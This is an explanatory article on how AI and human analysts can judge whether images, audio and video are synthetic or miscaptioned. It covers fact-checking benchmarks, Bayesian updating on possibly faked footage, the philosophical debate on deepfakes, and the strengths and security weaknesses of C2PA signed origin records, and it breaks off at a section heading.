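# How AI analysts should weigh images, audio and video that may be synthetic

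## What can be false about an image, recording or video

Media verification means checking whether an image, audio recording or video supports the claim someone is using it to make. Journalists, fact-checkers and analysts of open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from publicly available material, such as social media posts) do it daily. For a long time they mostly dealt with old or mislabelled footage, and occasionally with retouched photographs. Generative models, which produce pictures, voices and video from written requests, have also made it easy to create scenes that no camera recorded. People have also begun asking AI to do the checking, often by pasting a picture into a chatbot and asking whether it is real.

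"Real" is an imprecise word because it covers three questions whose answers can differ. Origin is how the file was made, whether by a camera or microphone, a generative model, an editing program, a game engine, or some mixture of these. Context is the place, time and event that the file shows. The claim is the statement that somebody uses the file to support, and it can be true or false regardless of the file's origin and context.

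### How origin, context and claim come apart

Suppose a river floods a town on a Tuesday night and the water reaches the town hall. A resident who took no photographs asks an image generator for a picture of the flooded square and posts it as tonight's view. The picture is synthetic media, meaning that a generative model produced all or part of it. It doesn't record a real moment, although the water did reach the town hall. Someone who shows that the picture is synthetic has therefore learned nothing about whether the river flooded. Such pictures also circulate after real disasters. *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO)'s network of fact-checkers, lists AI-generated content about the floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories with the widest circulation in Europe.

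Another post carries a phone video of a flood in a different town three years earlier. A camera recorded every frame, and only the caption is wrong. Miscaptioned media is genuine material presented as showing another place, time or event. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact deals with it regularly. Its article *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) covers one case. *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) covers another, in which people shared an older clip as footage of an incident on 13 November at RAF Lakenheath, a US air base in Suffolk. A search of the market video for traces of a generator would have found none, and would not have tested the claim that the video showed a strike on Israel.

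A local paper publishes a photograph of the town hall during a flood. The photographer has brightened it and used an AI tool to erase a smear from the lens. Strictly, the file is now partly synthetic, but the stated place and time and the claim it supports are still true. Someone else could use the same tool to raise the waterline by a metre, and the picture would then support a false claim about the flood's depth. The label "edited with AI" would fit both versions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of ways to establish where media came from, calls such material "mixed", between authentic and fully synthetic. Audio can be altered too. *FIFA World Cup 2026* (EDMO, 2026) reports that people used AI during the tournament to fake racist remarks by match commentators.

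Game footage can be passed off as real without fitting any of these descriptions. A player might record a bombing run in a combat game, and a stranger might repost it as last night's air strike. The game's software drew the scene without a camera or a generative model, so an analyst who asks only whether AI made the video will correctly answer no but still be misled about what it shows. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Indian Air Force MiG-29 Crashing And Ejecting Pilot* (2026) traces one supposed crash to the online game War Thunder.

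A single post can mix most of these. In October 2026 Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran'* (2026) examined a one-minute video of eight clips whose caption referred to US strikes on 140 targets in Iran. The US had said that it struck 140 military targets there on 11 July. Three of the clips were visibly marked "render footage", and the caption on the earliest copies Full Fact found had described them as a possible scenario. One clip matched footage of an Israeli strike on a Lebanese village, and another showed a tower collapsing in Gaza in October 2023. Two more seemed to be fake. Full Fact could not establish where or when the remaining clip was filmed. The compilation did not show the attacks, although the event in the caption and some of the footage were real.

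The same rendered clips were fairly harmless under their first caption and false under a later one. *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (2020), an interview and diary study that predates the current generators, makes the general point that visual misinformation depends on how a post presents an image. An unaltered photograph of a crowd becomes misinformation only beside a misleading statement about what it depicts. Most research tools do not fully apply this point. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) describes separate families of methods, some that look for a mismatch between image and caption and others that look for forgery inside the image. A tool from either family can give a correct answer without addressing the other question.

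One recent test set does keep the questions apart. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, assembled 25,000 claims from the work of 104 fact-checking organisations and scored each on up to four properties:

- authenticity: whether the media is what a camera or microphone recorded. Fabricated items can carry a further tag: AI-generated, manipulated (a real recording that somebody altered to change its meaning) or forged (an invention made mostly by hand)
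- contextualisation: whether the claim presents the media correctly
- veracity: whether the statement is true
- context coverage: whether a true statement misleads by leaving something out

The overall verdict, called integrity, is the worst of the last three scores. Authenticity does not directly affect it, which is right because a generated picture that its poster describes as generated deceives nobody. In a release of the dataset with 24,000 claims, 5,405 media items had a false context and 3,303 were fabricated, so at least 2,102 had a false context but were not found to be fabricated.

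### What an AI analyst is, and what reaches it

From here on, "AI analyst" means a language model or a multimodal model (one that takes in pictures or sound as well as text) that judges whether media supports a claim, alone or with search and forensic tools. Its reliability depends a good deal on what it is given.

The simplest kind of AI analyst is a chatbot given an uploaded picture and asked "is this real?" It receives the pixels, perhaps at reduced resolution. It may also receive the metadata, which is information stored alongside the pixels, such as the time of capture and the camera model. Even then, ordinary metadata in the common Exif format is weak evidence because, as Young and colleagues point out, anyone can easily edit it. A screenshot is worse because it is a new file, with metadata about the screenshot and none of the original's history. If the user pastes only a link, the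 model may never load the media, and its answer then rests on the surrounding text or on what it retained from training.

Video loses more information before it reaches a model. When Rothermel and colleagues tested models on their claims, only Google's Gemini models processed video directly. The others received five evenly spaced frames and a transcript of the speech. Five frames from the eight-clip Iran compilation would omit at least three clips entirely. A transcript includes the words but not the sound of the voice, so a model can't use it to tell a cloned voice from the real speaker's.

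A model with tools can look beyond the file by searching for earlier copies, reading the original's metadata, checking a signature or running a forensic program. Search alone made a large difference to most of the models in the VERITAS test of early 2026. Error for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.453 to 0.183, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is roughly what a model would score by always answering "not enough information". Error for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rose from 0.826 to 0.841, so having access to search does not guarantee that a model will use it well.

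In the remaining arrangement, the model is part of a newsroom or intelligence workflow. It might sort incoming footage or draft an assessment, and a person makes the decision. That person can phone the uploader and ask for the original file, which a chatbot in a browser window generally cannot do. The model may also have access to evidence that the public lacks. For example, Young and colleagues recommend that companies let forensic investigators see weaker signals of origin but not display them to the public.

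Whatever the arrangement, the evidence comes from a fairly short list of signals:

- Signed records: a history of the file's making and editing under a digital signature, usually in the industry standard called Content Credentials, or C2PA.
- Watermarks: imperceptible signals in the picture or sound, mostly placed there by the generator that made it.
- Detector scores: the output of classifiers trained to separate synthetic from captured media.
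- The model's own visual judgment: its opinion of the lighting, anatomy, lettering and so on.
- Search matches: other copies of the item online, with their dates and captions.
- Independent witnesses: people, cameras or instruments whose evidence does not depend on the item under examination.

Signed records, watermarks, detectors and visual judgment are mainly evidence about a file's origin, while search matches are mainly evidence about its context. Independent witnesses can settle the claim even when the file proves nothing. Young and colleagues stress that a valid signed record does not prove that the content is true. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material look synthetic and synthetic material look authentic. How much any signal should change a belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if a hypothesis is true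 than if it is false.

### Two errors and a base rate

False acceptance means treating a fabricated or miscaptioned item as what somebody says it is. In the flooded town, a reader who takes the generated image of the square for a photograph makes this error, even though the water did reach the town hall. False rejection means treating a genuine, correctly described item as fabricated or miscaptioned. An editor does this by throwing out the brightened photograph because a program flagged an AI edit.

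An analyst that mixes up the three questions can easily make either error. If it answers "not AI-generated" about the market fire in the UAE, it is right about the origin, but the user may well think it has confirmed the caption. Withholding judgment, as Full Fact did with one of the eight clips, avoids both errors but may leave good evidence unused.

Which error is more dangerous depends partly on the base rate, the share of items of a given kind that are fabricated. Published figures give a rough idea of the trend. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fact-checked media, found that AI-generated images were extremely rare until 2023, when their share began to rise quickly. False context was still more common when the survey's data ended late that year. In the VERITAS data, AI-generated media passed 25% of claims by the end of 2025. EDMO counted 1,361 fact-checks published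 by 32 organisations in June 2026, of which 210 (15%) were about AI-made or AI-manipulated content. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

These figures are shares of what fact-checkers chose to examine, which is mostly items that look harmful or doubtful. They are not base rates for the pictures that reach a chatbot or a news agency. The selection is so strong that only about 0.3% of the published reviews that Rothermel and colleagues drew on yielded a claim that was acceptable as it stood, so they had to write corrected versions of false claims to balance their test. An analyst that applied the fact-checkers' proportions to the pictures on a photographer's memory card would reject nearly all of them.

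### Calibration and the Brier score

An analyst that answers only "real" or "fake" leaves out how sure it is, which a user deciding whether to publish needs to know. An analyst is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated analyst gives each of a hundred items an 80% chance of being synthetic, about eighty of them will be. But calibration is not enough. Where 15% of items are synthetic, an analyst that gives every item a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user tell which ones are synthetic.

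The Brier score rewards both qualities. For each judgment, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here are four invented judgments on whether an item is synthetic:

| Item | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the flooded square | 0.90 | synthetic (1) | 0.01 |
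| Old video of another flood | 0.20 | captured (0) | 0.04 |
| Voice message from a politician | 0.60 | synthetic (1) | 0.16 |
| Photograph of a real air strike | 0.95 | captured (0) | 0.90 |

The squares add up to about 1.11, and dividing by four gives 0.28. An analyst that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. This analyst did worse than that, despite being on the right side of 0.5 for three items out of four, because of one confident false rejection. If it had said 0.60 about the air strike, it would still have been on the wrong side, but its score would have been 0.14. The old flood video scores well here despite its false caption because the question was only about origin, which shows why a probability means little unless the analyst states which question it answers.

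The error measure in VERITAS is closely related to the Brier score, but its scores run from −1 to +1 instead of 0 to 1, which makes every squared error four times as large. If we read the scores as probabilities, Claude Opus 4.6's error of 0.183 with search is a Brier score of about 0.046. Rothermel and colleagues regard 0.1 on their own scale as a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking, and no model they tested came near it.

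An average like this can hide whether an analyst tends to doubt sound claims or trust compromised ones. Many of the models in the test leaned strongly towards calling claims compromised. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.049 on compromised claims and 1.210 on sound ones, where it would have done better to answer "not enough information" every time. Its overall error was 0.636 because the test was half sound claims and half compromised ones. If its error on each kind of claim stayed the same, its average would drop to about 0.05, well within the acceptable range, on a stream like the fact-checkers' own, where 0.3% of claims are sound. On a stream where 95% of claims were sound, it would rise to about 1.15.

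## How much a picture should change a belief when pictures can be faked

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a river reached the town hall. The river was high and the hall stands near the bank, so before seeing any pictures the analyst puts the chance at 20%. Then an unknown account posts a clip that seems to show water on the town hall steps. The clip should raise the estimate, but how far depends on how often such clips appear when the water hasn't reached the hall.

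### Updating in odds

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 0.25. The rule then needs a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. A likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the analyst's odds from 0.25 to 1, which raises the probability from 20% to 50%. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

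Let E be the event that the water reached the hall. Let g be the chance that genuine footage of E surfaces if E happened. Let f be the chance that a convincing false clip surfaces, and assume for now that f is the same whether or not E happened. False clips include generated clips, edited clips and old clips with new captions, since the analyst could mistake any of these for footage of E.

If E did not happen, there is no genuine footage of it, so a clip surfaces with probability f. If E did happen, genuine footage surfaces with probability g. In the remaining 1 − g of cases it does not, but a false clip may surface anyway, with probability f. The likelihood ratio divides the chance of seeing a clip if E happened by the chance of seeing one if it did not:

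likelihood ratio = [g + (1 − g)f] / f

Suppose g is 0.6, because people in the square would probably have filmed the water. With f at 0.1, the ratio is 0.64/0.1, or 6.4. The odds go from 0.25 to 1.6, and belief rises to about 62%. With f at 0.4, the ratio for an identical clip is 0.76/0.4, or 1.9, and belief reaches only about 32%.

The expression in square brackets is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the ratio cannot exceed 1/f. Better camera coverage doesn't raise this limit. The table gives the ratio and the resulting belief for a starting belief of 20%.

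| f | g = 0.1 | g = 0.6 | Ceiling (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.9, 73% | 60.4, 94% | 100, 96% |
| 0.1 | 1.9, 32% | 6.4, 62% | 10, 71% |
| 0.4 | 1.15, 22% | 1.9, 32% | 2.5, 38% |
| 0.8 | 1.03, 20% | 1.15, 22% | 1.25, 24% |

The formula is equivalent to 1 + g(1 − f)/f, so the ratio stays above 1 as long as g is above zero and f is below 1. Under these assumptions, a clip always provides some evidence, though very little at the bottom of the table.

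The absence of footage is also evidence. Let g be the chance that genuine footage surfaces if the event happened, and f the chance that a fake surfaces whether or not it happened. If no clip surfaces, the likelihood ratio is (1 − g)(1 − f) divided by (1 − f), which is 1 − g. With g at 0.6, an analyst who looks for footage and finds none should lower their belief that the event happened from 20% to about 9%, however common fakes are.

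### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the analyst can't tell a genuine clip from a false one. A detector score or a signed record would add another likelihood ratio, and the analyst could multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence were independent. The formula also assumes that the analyst would see a clip if one surfaced, which isn't true of someone who receives only what one side in a war chooses to forward.

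The weakest assumption is that f is the same whether or not the event happened. The formula can still hold when genuine and fake footage are somewhat dependent. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) imagines a political opposition that is about to fake a video of a politician using a slur, but cancels the plan when a genuine video of the slur comes out. The formula holds in this case because it counts a fake clip only when there is no genuine footage.

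The formula for the ratio needs changing if forgers are more active when E has not happened. If f₁ is the chance of a fake clip when E is true and f₀ is the chance when E is false, the ratio becomes [g + (1 − g)f₁]/f₀. Starting from 0.1 for both, doubling f₀ halves the ratio to 3.2 and lowers belief to 44%. Tripling f₁ instead raises the ratio only to 7.2 and belief to 64%. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on estimating f₀, the chance that someone would have released such a clip if E had not happened.

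A clip can be evidence against the event it shows. For a private meeting that hardly anyone could have filmed, the chance of a genuine clip if the meeting happened (g) might be 0.05, and the chance of a fake might be 0.1 if it happened (f₁) and 0.3 if it didn't (f₀). The likelihood ratio is then about 0.48, so a 20% belief that the meeting happened should fall to about 11%.

Details that a forger could not know have the opposite effect. Suppose builders put up scaffolding on the town hall that morning, and the clip shows it. Genuine footage from that night would always show the scaffolding, but perhaps only one false clip in twenty would. For clips that show it, f falls from 0.4 to 0.02, the ratio rises from 1.9 to about 30, and belief reaches 88%. This works only if the analyst can confirm the scaffolding from another source and the forger did not know about it. If a neighbour photographed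 the square that afternoon and asked an editing program to add water, the fake would show the scaffolding too.

### What follows when the clip turns out to be fake

If the analyst proves that the town hall clip came from a generator, the evidence is now that a false clip surfaced. That had the same probability, f, whether or not the water reached the hall, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief in E goes back to 20%. Proving the clip fake removes its support for E but does not count as evidence against E.

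Belief may still end up below 20% for other reasons. If a thorough search has also found no genuine footage, that absence lowers belief to 9%, with a ratio of 1 − g. The same ratio applies if forgers give up once genuine footage appears, as in Harris's example, because a fake in circulation is then a sign that no genuine footage came out. If fakes are more likely when E did not happen, exposing one is mild evidence against E, with a ratio of f₁/f₀.

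That last ratio can also go above 1, because real events prompt people to share fakes. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page lists a check on AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport, both of which people shared as pictures of recent attacks on Riyadh airport. The charity's summary treats the attacks as real. An analyst who debunked both clips and concluded that nobody had attacked the airport would have been wrong. Harris borrows a similar example from the philosopher Barry Stroud, in which someone who has taken a hallucinogenic drug seems to see leaves all over the bed, and the bed may really be covered in leaves.

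### Where a value for f could come from

An analyst could estimate f₀ directly by collecting rumours of one kind that proved false, such as reports of attacks on airports, and counting how many came with a convincing clip. If 40 out of 100 did, f₀ would be about 0.4. Fact-checkers' archives are a poor source for this count because they over-represent rumours that came with a clip. Someone would have to log the rumours as they arrived, whether or not they came with one.

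The total number of fakes in the world is not much use in deciding how far to trust a particular video. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) cites figures from the security firm Deeptrace, which found about 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, 96% of them pornographic. (A deepfake is a recording that machine learning has altered or produced, typically to show a person doing or saying something they never did.) Harris argues that only relevant fakes matter, so even an enormous number of pornographic deepfakes does little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech. He admits that relevance is hard to define.

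Harris argues that fakes undermine evidence to the degree that an environment is prone to contain them. He rejects the view that the mere ability to make fakes is what undermines evidence, because a video of a politician uttering a platitude is just as easy to fake as one of the same politician uttering a slur, yet the slur is the one to worry about. He also rejects the view that only existing fakes undermine evidence. The quantity f expresses this proneness as a number for a particular claim and a particular analyst. It depends on the analyst because a fake has to convince somebody. An expert on snakes isn't fooled by a harmless species with a venomous one's markings, and an analyst that recognises a well-known fake can leave it out of f.

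People can reuse an old clip to support a new false claim. In October 2026, Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) examined an AI-generated explosion that had circulated since 2025 and that people were now linking to supposed Ukrainian military losses. For something as generic as a large explosion, false clips are available within minutes of any rumour, so f should be high from the start. Faking a specific scene, such as water on the steps of a particular town hall, used to take more work. Image and video generators have removed much of that work, so old intuitions about which scenes are worth faking probably lead analysts to trust such clips too much.

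### Why a share of checked claims is not a base rate

The base rate helps an analyst judge an item's origin, while f helps in judging whether E happened. If a thousand residents film a real flood and one person posts a generated picture of it, the base rate among those items is about 0.1%, even though a false item surfaced. If there is no flood and the generated picture is the only item, the base rate is 100%.

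Published shares measure neither quantity. Full Fact's October 2026 figure was nearly a quarter, and EDMO's for June was 15%. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found that AI was involved in 1,229 of 3,876 claims (32%) that debunking organisations around the world examined between 1 January and 22 July. These figures must differ partly because the counts include different things. Fabricated text was the most common type of claim in ImageWhisperer's sample, so its 32% is not a share of pictures. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, counts false statements from chatbots alongside fabricated audio, video and images.

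Selection is the larger problem, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows how large it can be. The odds that a fact-checked item is an AI-generated falsehood equal the odds in circulation multiplied by fact-checkers' preference for such items over others. The published share of one quarter is odds of 1 to 3. If fact-checkers were 33 times as likely to pick up an AI-generated falsehood as any other item, the odds in circulation would be 1 to 99, a base rate of 1%. If they had no preference, the base rate would be 25%, so the published share is consistent with either rate.

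Fact-checks could also undercount synthetic media as a whole, since a generated sunset that deceives nobody never reaches a fact-checker. A count of claims also doesn't reflect how many people see each one. The 112 items in the Westminster study had tens of millions of views in total, and Full Fact describes the set as a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample. A chatbot's users will mostly ask about things that many people have seen, that look odd, or that a relative has just sent them. The chatbot's operator could estimate the base rate for these queries by having people properly investigate a random sample. A news agency could do the same with its incoming footage.

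Old figures on the prevalence of fakes are useful mainly as history. *AMMeBa*'s data ended just as AI-generated images were starting to become more common. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* reports that the charity had predicted, based on the claims it was correcting in 2024, that AI would be a relatively small part of misinformation. Less than two years later, AI's share was approaching a quarter. A language model that learned how common fakes are from text of that period could start with an estimate that is much too low.

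### The philosophers' dispute

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), written when convincing deepfakes were still rare, the philosopher Don Fallis argued that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. He compared them to harmless king snakes whose colouring resembles that of the venomous coral snake. Where king snakes also live, the colouring is a weaker sign of venom, because the strength of the sign depends on how much more likely a venomous snake is to have that colouring than a harmless one.

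That comparison of probabilities is a likelihood ratio, and Fallis's main claim follows from the formula because the ratio falls as f rises. He takes his account of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures it by dividing the belief after a signal by the belief before it and taking the logarithm. By that measure, the town hall clip would carry 2.3 bits with no fakes, but it carries about 1.6 bits when f is 0.1 and 0.7 bits when f is 0.4.

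How much this matters depends on where f starts. If f doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio halves from about 600 to 300, but belief in the flood falls only from 99.3% to 98.7%. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, a reply to Fallis, argues similarly that the threat may be negligible even if false positives increase. Both sides can accept the formula, but they need evidence about f, which the snake analogy doesn't supply.

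Another worry is that a belief based on a real video may be true only by luck. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares online video to a well-known philosophical puzzle in which a traveller looks at the one real barn in a district full of barn façades. The traveller's belief is true, but many philosophers deny that it is knowledge. Matthews argues that one leading theory of knowledge would lead to scepticism about online videos in general. The formula gives only a degree of belief, so it cannot settle what counts as knowledge, but an editor can still act on 94%.

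Rini is concerned more with how recordings support testimony, meaning what people tell each other, than with any single video. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop". Sometimes a recording corrects a false account directly. In 1974, after Richard Nixon had spent months denying it, a White House tape showed that he had ordered interference in the Watergate investigation. More often, she thinks, people stay honest because they might be recorded. She fears that viewers will come to distrust all recordings by reflex and give a video no more weight than a person's word.

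Direct correction is sensitive to f, the chance that a fake would appear whether or not the event happened. Suppose a trusted official's denial has left only a 5% chance that he gave a certain order, and then a tape of the order appears. If g, the chance that a real tape would appear if he gave the order, is 0.6 and f is 0.01, the tape raises the 5% to 76%, enough to overturn the denial. If f is 0.4, the tape raises it to only 9%. Rini imagines a tape of Donald Trump colluding with Russian agents, released late in the 2020 campaign. She says she would doubt it despite her low opinion of him, because many people would have a motive to make such a tape whether or not he had colluded. Her reasoning assumes that f is the same in both cases, and if f is high, her doubt is justified.

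Viewers who ignore a clip altogether, out of the reflexive distrust she predicts, treat its ratio as 1. That is correct only if genuine footage never surfaces or a false clip always does. When f is 0.1, a viewer who ignores the town hall clip stays at 20% instead of rising to 62%, a mistake that benefits anyone with something to hide.

Part of the backstop also remains when f rises. Rini notes that people can expect cameras around them in public but mostly not at home, so g is high for public events. Where g is high, missing footage counts heavily against a claim, by the factor 1 − g, which doesn't depend on f. She describes how Trump hinted in 2017 that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had fired, and how many observers held it against him when no tapes appeared. But a person in that position may now be able to fake the tapes.

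Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, denies that recordings ever had the special standing that Rini gives them. In his view, people who believe a photograph rely on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on the rules it enforces. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules, but so did many earlier pictures and films. In 1871 the Paris portrait photographer Eugène Appert staged atrocities by the Paris Commune with actors, pasted on the heads of real Communards and sold the results as photographs. Film-makers used toy boats to represent naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. He argues that deepfakes therefore make video less reliable only by degree, and that anyone who calls them a catastrophe must be equally sceptical about recordings throughout their history.

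The history shows that f was never zero. It also suggests that f can fall without any change in the camera, since newspaper photographers won trust around the turn of the twentieth century by publicly committing themselves to accuracy and using "faker" as a term of abuse. But general scepticism follows only if f was as high in the past, for comparable claims and sources, as it is now. Some of his reassurance is also out of date. He cites the clumsy 2022 fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin, and the skill and large image collections that a good deepfake then required. A difference of degree can also be large. Raising f from 0.01 to 0.4 lowers the figure for the town hall clip from 94% to 32%.

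Habgood-Coote is more convincing about what a backstop has to be. Rini requires it to be a different kind of evidence from testimony, while he suggests that people may simply check various sources against one another. Bayes' rule doesn't favour any special kind of evidence. A witness's report has a likelihood ratio too, and a recording that is only as good as a careful witness can still correct a careless one. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, likewise looks for better backstops in institutions instead of in digital technology.

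Social practices affect the formula by making f differ between sources. Suppose the local paper sends a photographer who would lose her job for faking. The chance that she films the water may be only 0.1, because she has other streets to cover, but the chance that she files a false clip may be 0.001. The ratio is then about 101, and her clip alone raises the analyst's belief from 20% to 96%. If the paper merely reposts the anonymous clip, the analyst can't use her f, because the rules that keep it low apply to what she films herself.

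## Signed origin records and watermarks

A clip from the local paper's photographer is strong evidence because she would lose her job for faking it. Once strangers have reposted it, an analyst needs a way to confirm that it is still the clip she shot. Signed origin records, which travel with the file, address this problem. Watermarks, by contrast, mostly mark what generators have produced.

### How a camera signs a photograph

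Content Credentials, the main standard for signed records, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. C2PA (2025), in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, sets out what goes into one. Suppose the photographer's camera supports the standard. When she photographs the town hall, the camera takes these steps:

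1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. The standard lists 20 kinds and requires two of them. One of the two is a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited".
2. It writes the other required assertion, which binds the record to the picture. This contains a hash, a short code that the camera computes from the file's bytes and that comes out differently if anyone changes those bytes.
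3. It bundles the assertions together and signs the bundle with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise a bank's website.
5. If it is online, it asks an independent time-stamping service to sign the current time, as evidence that the file and its record existed by then.

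When a picture editor brightens the photograph, the editing program writes a new record that lists the original as an "ingredient". If the editor also uses an AI tool to erase a lens smear from the image, the program can add that edit to the record's list of actions.

According to Young and colleagues, a validator program looks for a signed record, checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a trust list, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. C2PA manages the official trust list through its Conformance Program, which vets products and certificate authorities.

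The signer is usually a product rather than a person. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* that the tool, such as a camera or an editing program, now signs the main record. A publisher that wants to put its name to a picture adds a separate identity statement and signs it with a second certificate. A valid record on the flood photograph might therefore identify the camera model but not the photographer or her newspaper.

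### Valid, broken and missing records

A valid record shows that someone holding a particular key signed particular statements about a file, and that nobody has changed the file's protected parts since. It doesn't show that the statements are true. C2PA says this itself, and describes the records as a complement to fact-checking. Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as the murderers of the Paris Commune. If he had used a modern camera that signs its images, it would have signed these correctly and a validator would have passed them.

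A record can still help establish context if it includes the time and place of capture. A signed date of 2020 on the video of the market fire in the UAE would have contradicted the later caption about a strike on Israel. But dates and places are among the weaker parts of a record.

A record is broken when its hash or signature no longer passes verification. Forgery can cause this, but so can social media platforms when they change a picture's size or quality, which alters the bytes in ways a viewer wouldn't notice. IPTC notes that the software can't tell malicious changes from innocent ones. Analysts should look for the original file and treat the broken record as weak evidence until somebody has explained the break.

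Most files have no signed origin record. Few cameras write one, and according to C2PA's security documentation, the standard doesn't protect against complete removal of the record. LinkedIn puts a badge on images with valid records, but according to IPTC, the copy it displays no longer contains the record, so a reader can't use that copy to check the record in a validator.

Finding a valid camera record should change an analyst's estimate far more than finding none. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of genuine flood photographs reach the analyst with a valid record, and one fabricated picture in 10,000 does. A valid record then has a likelihood ratio of 200 in favour of a genuine photograph, and a missing record has a ratio of about 0.98. An analyst who was 80% sure that a picture was genuine should become 99.9% sure on finding a record, and stay just under 80% on finding none.

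These figures depend on the source. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, so an analyst should be suspicious of an unsigned file presented as the broadcaster's original. IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. Young and colleagues worry about that prospect because people who film atrocities often have no access to signing tools. Applying the same standard to footage from a bystander with an old phone would lead analysts to reject genuine evidence that is the hardest to replace.

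### The security analysis of April 2026

All of this assumes that the signatures, certificates and validators work as intended. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested that assumption in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). The team came from the forensic firm Hacker Factor, the US National Security Agency and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They examined the standard, several validators and the Conformance Program, and built a mathematical model of the signing process.

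They judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA claims to meet only two of them, which are detecting tampering with the record and detecting changes to the protected parts of the file. They added three that they consider essential: the signer and validator should agree on the time, validators should agree with one another, and a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

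The first weakness is that somebody can replace the timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Validators will then display the new date without a warning. If the time-stamping service is honest, the file must still have existed by the date shown, but it could be much older. This matters for verification because presenting old footage as new is one of the most common forms of miscaptioning.

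Recorded locations are also weak evidence, because the standard lets signers leave parts of a file outside the signature's protection, partly so that photographers can later remove sensitive locations. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stored its GPS position in an unprotected part of the file. The team changed the location in a photo taken with the phone, and a validator that C2PA lists as conforming displayed the false location without indicating that it had been changed.

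Certificates caused the most serious trouble. An issuer can revoke a certificate when someone misuses or steals its key, but C2PA doesn't require validators to check for revocation. Nikon revoked the Z6 III camera's certificate in November 2025, after a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on such an image as valid, while another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

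Golaszewski and colleagues found other files that one tool accepted and another rejected, and tools that gave conflicting results about whether an image was AI-generated. Records can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An analyst who read that failure as a sign of tampering would have rejected a genuine official image.

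C2PA does not appear to have answered the analysis directly. In a 2025 paper, it told earlier critics that such certificates have been in wide use for over 30 years, and that a faulty product is different from a faulty standard. The paper recommends that signers include proof that their certificate was valid when they signed. It also presents the Conformance Program as a check on products, but Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification relies largely on companies' reports about themselves, with no examination of the product's code or functions.

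IPTC wrote in July 2026 that recent versions of the standard have dealt with early security issues, for example by requiring secure timestamps. That doesn't address the critics' complaint, because requiring a timestamp doesn't prevent someone from replacing it. The April analysis also covers versions up to 2.4, the latest at the time. The critics say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

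The conclusion that C2PA fails on every goal sounds harsher than the evidence for ordinary files warrants. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's announcement of a talk on the same research, said two months earlier that C2PA does achieve its limited goal of making changes to the assertions evident. The harsher conclusion depends mainly on revocation, because an attacker with a compromised key can sign anything and a validator may not notice. If the key is safe, a valid signature is still strong evidence that nobody has altered the signed assertions. An analyst should put less weight on the displayed date and location, check separately for revocation, and try a second validator before relying on the result.

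### Which records deserve high confidence

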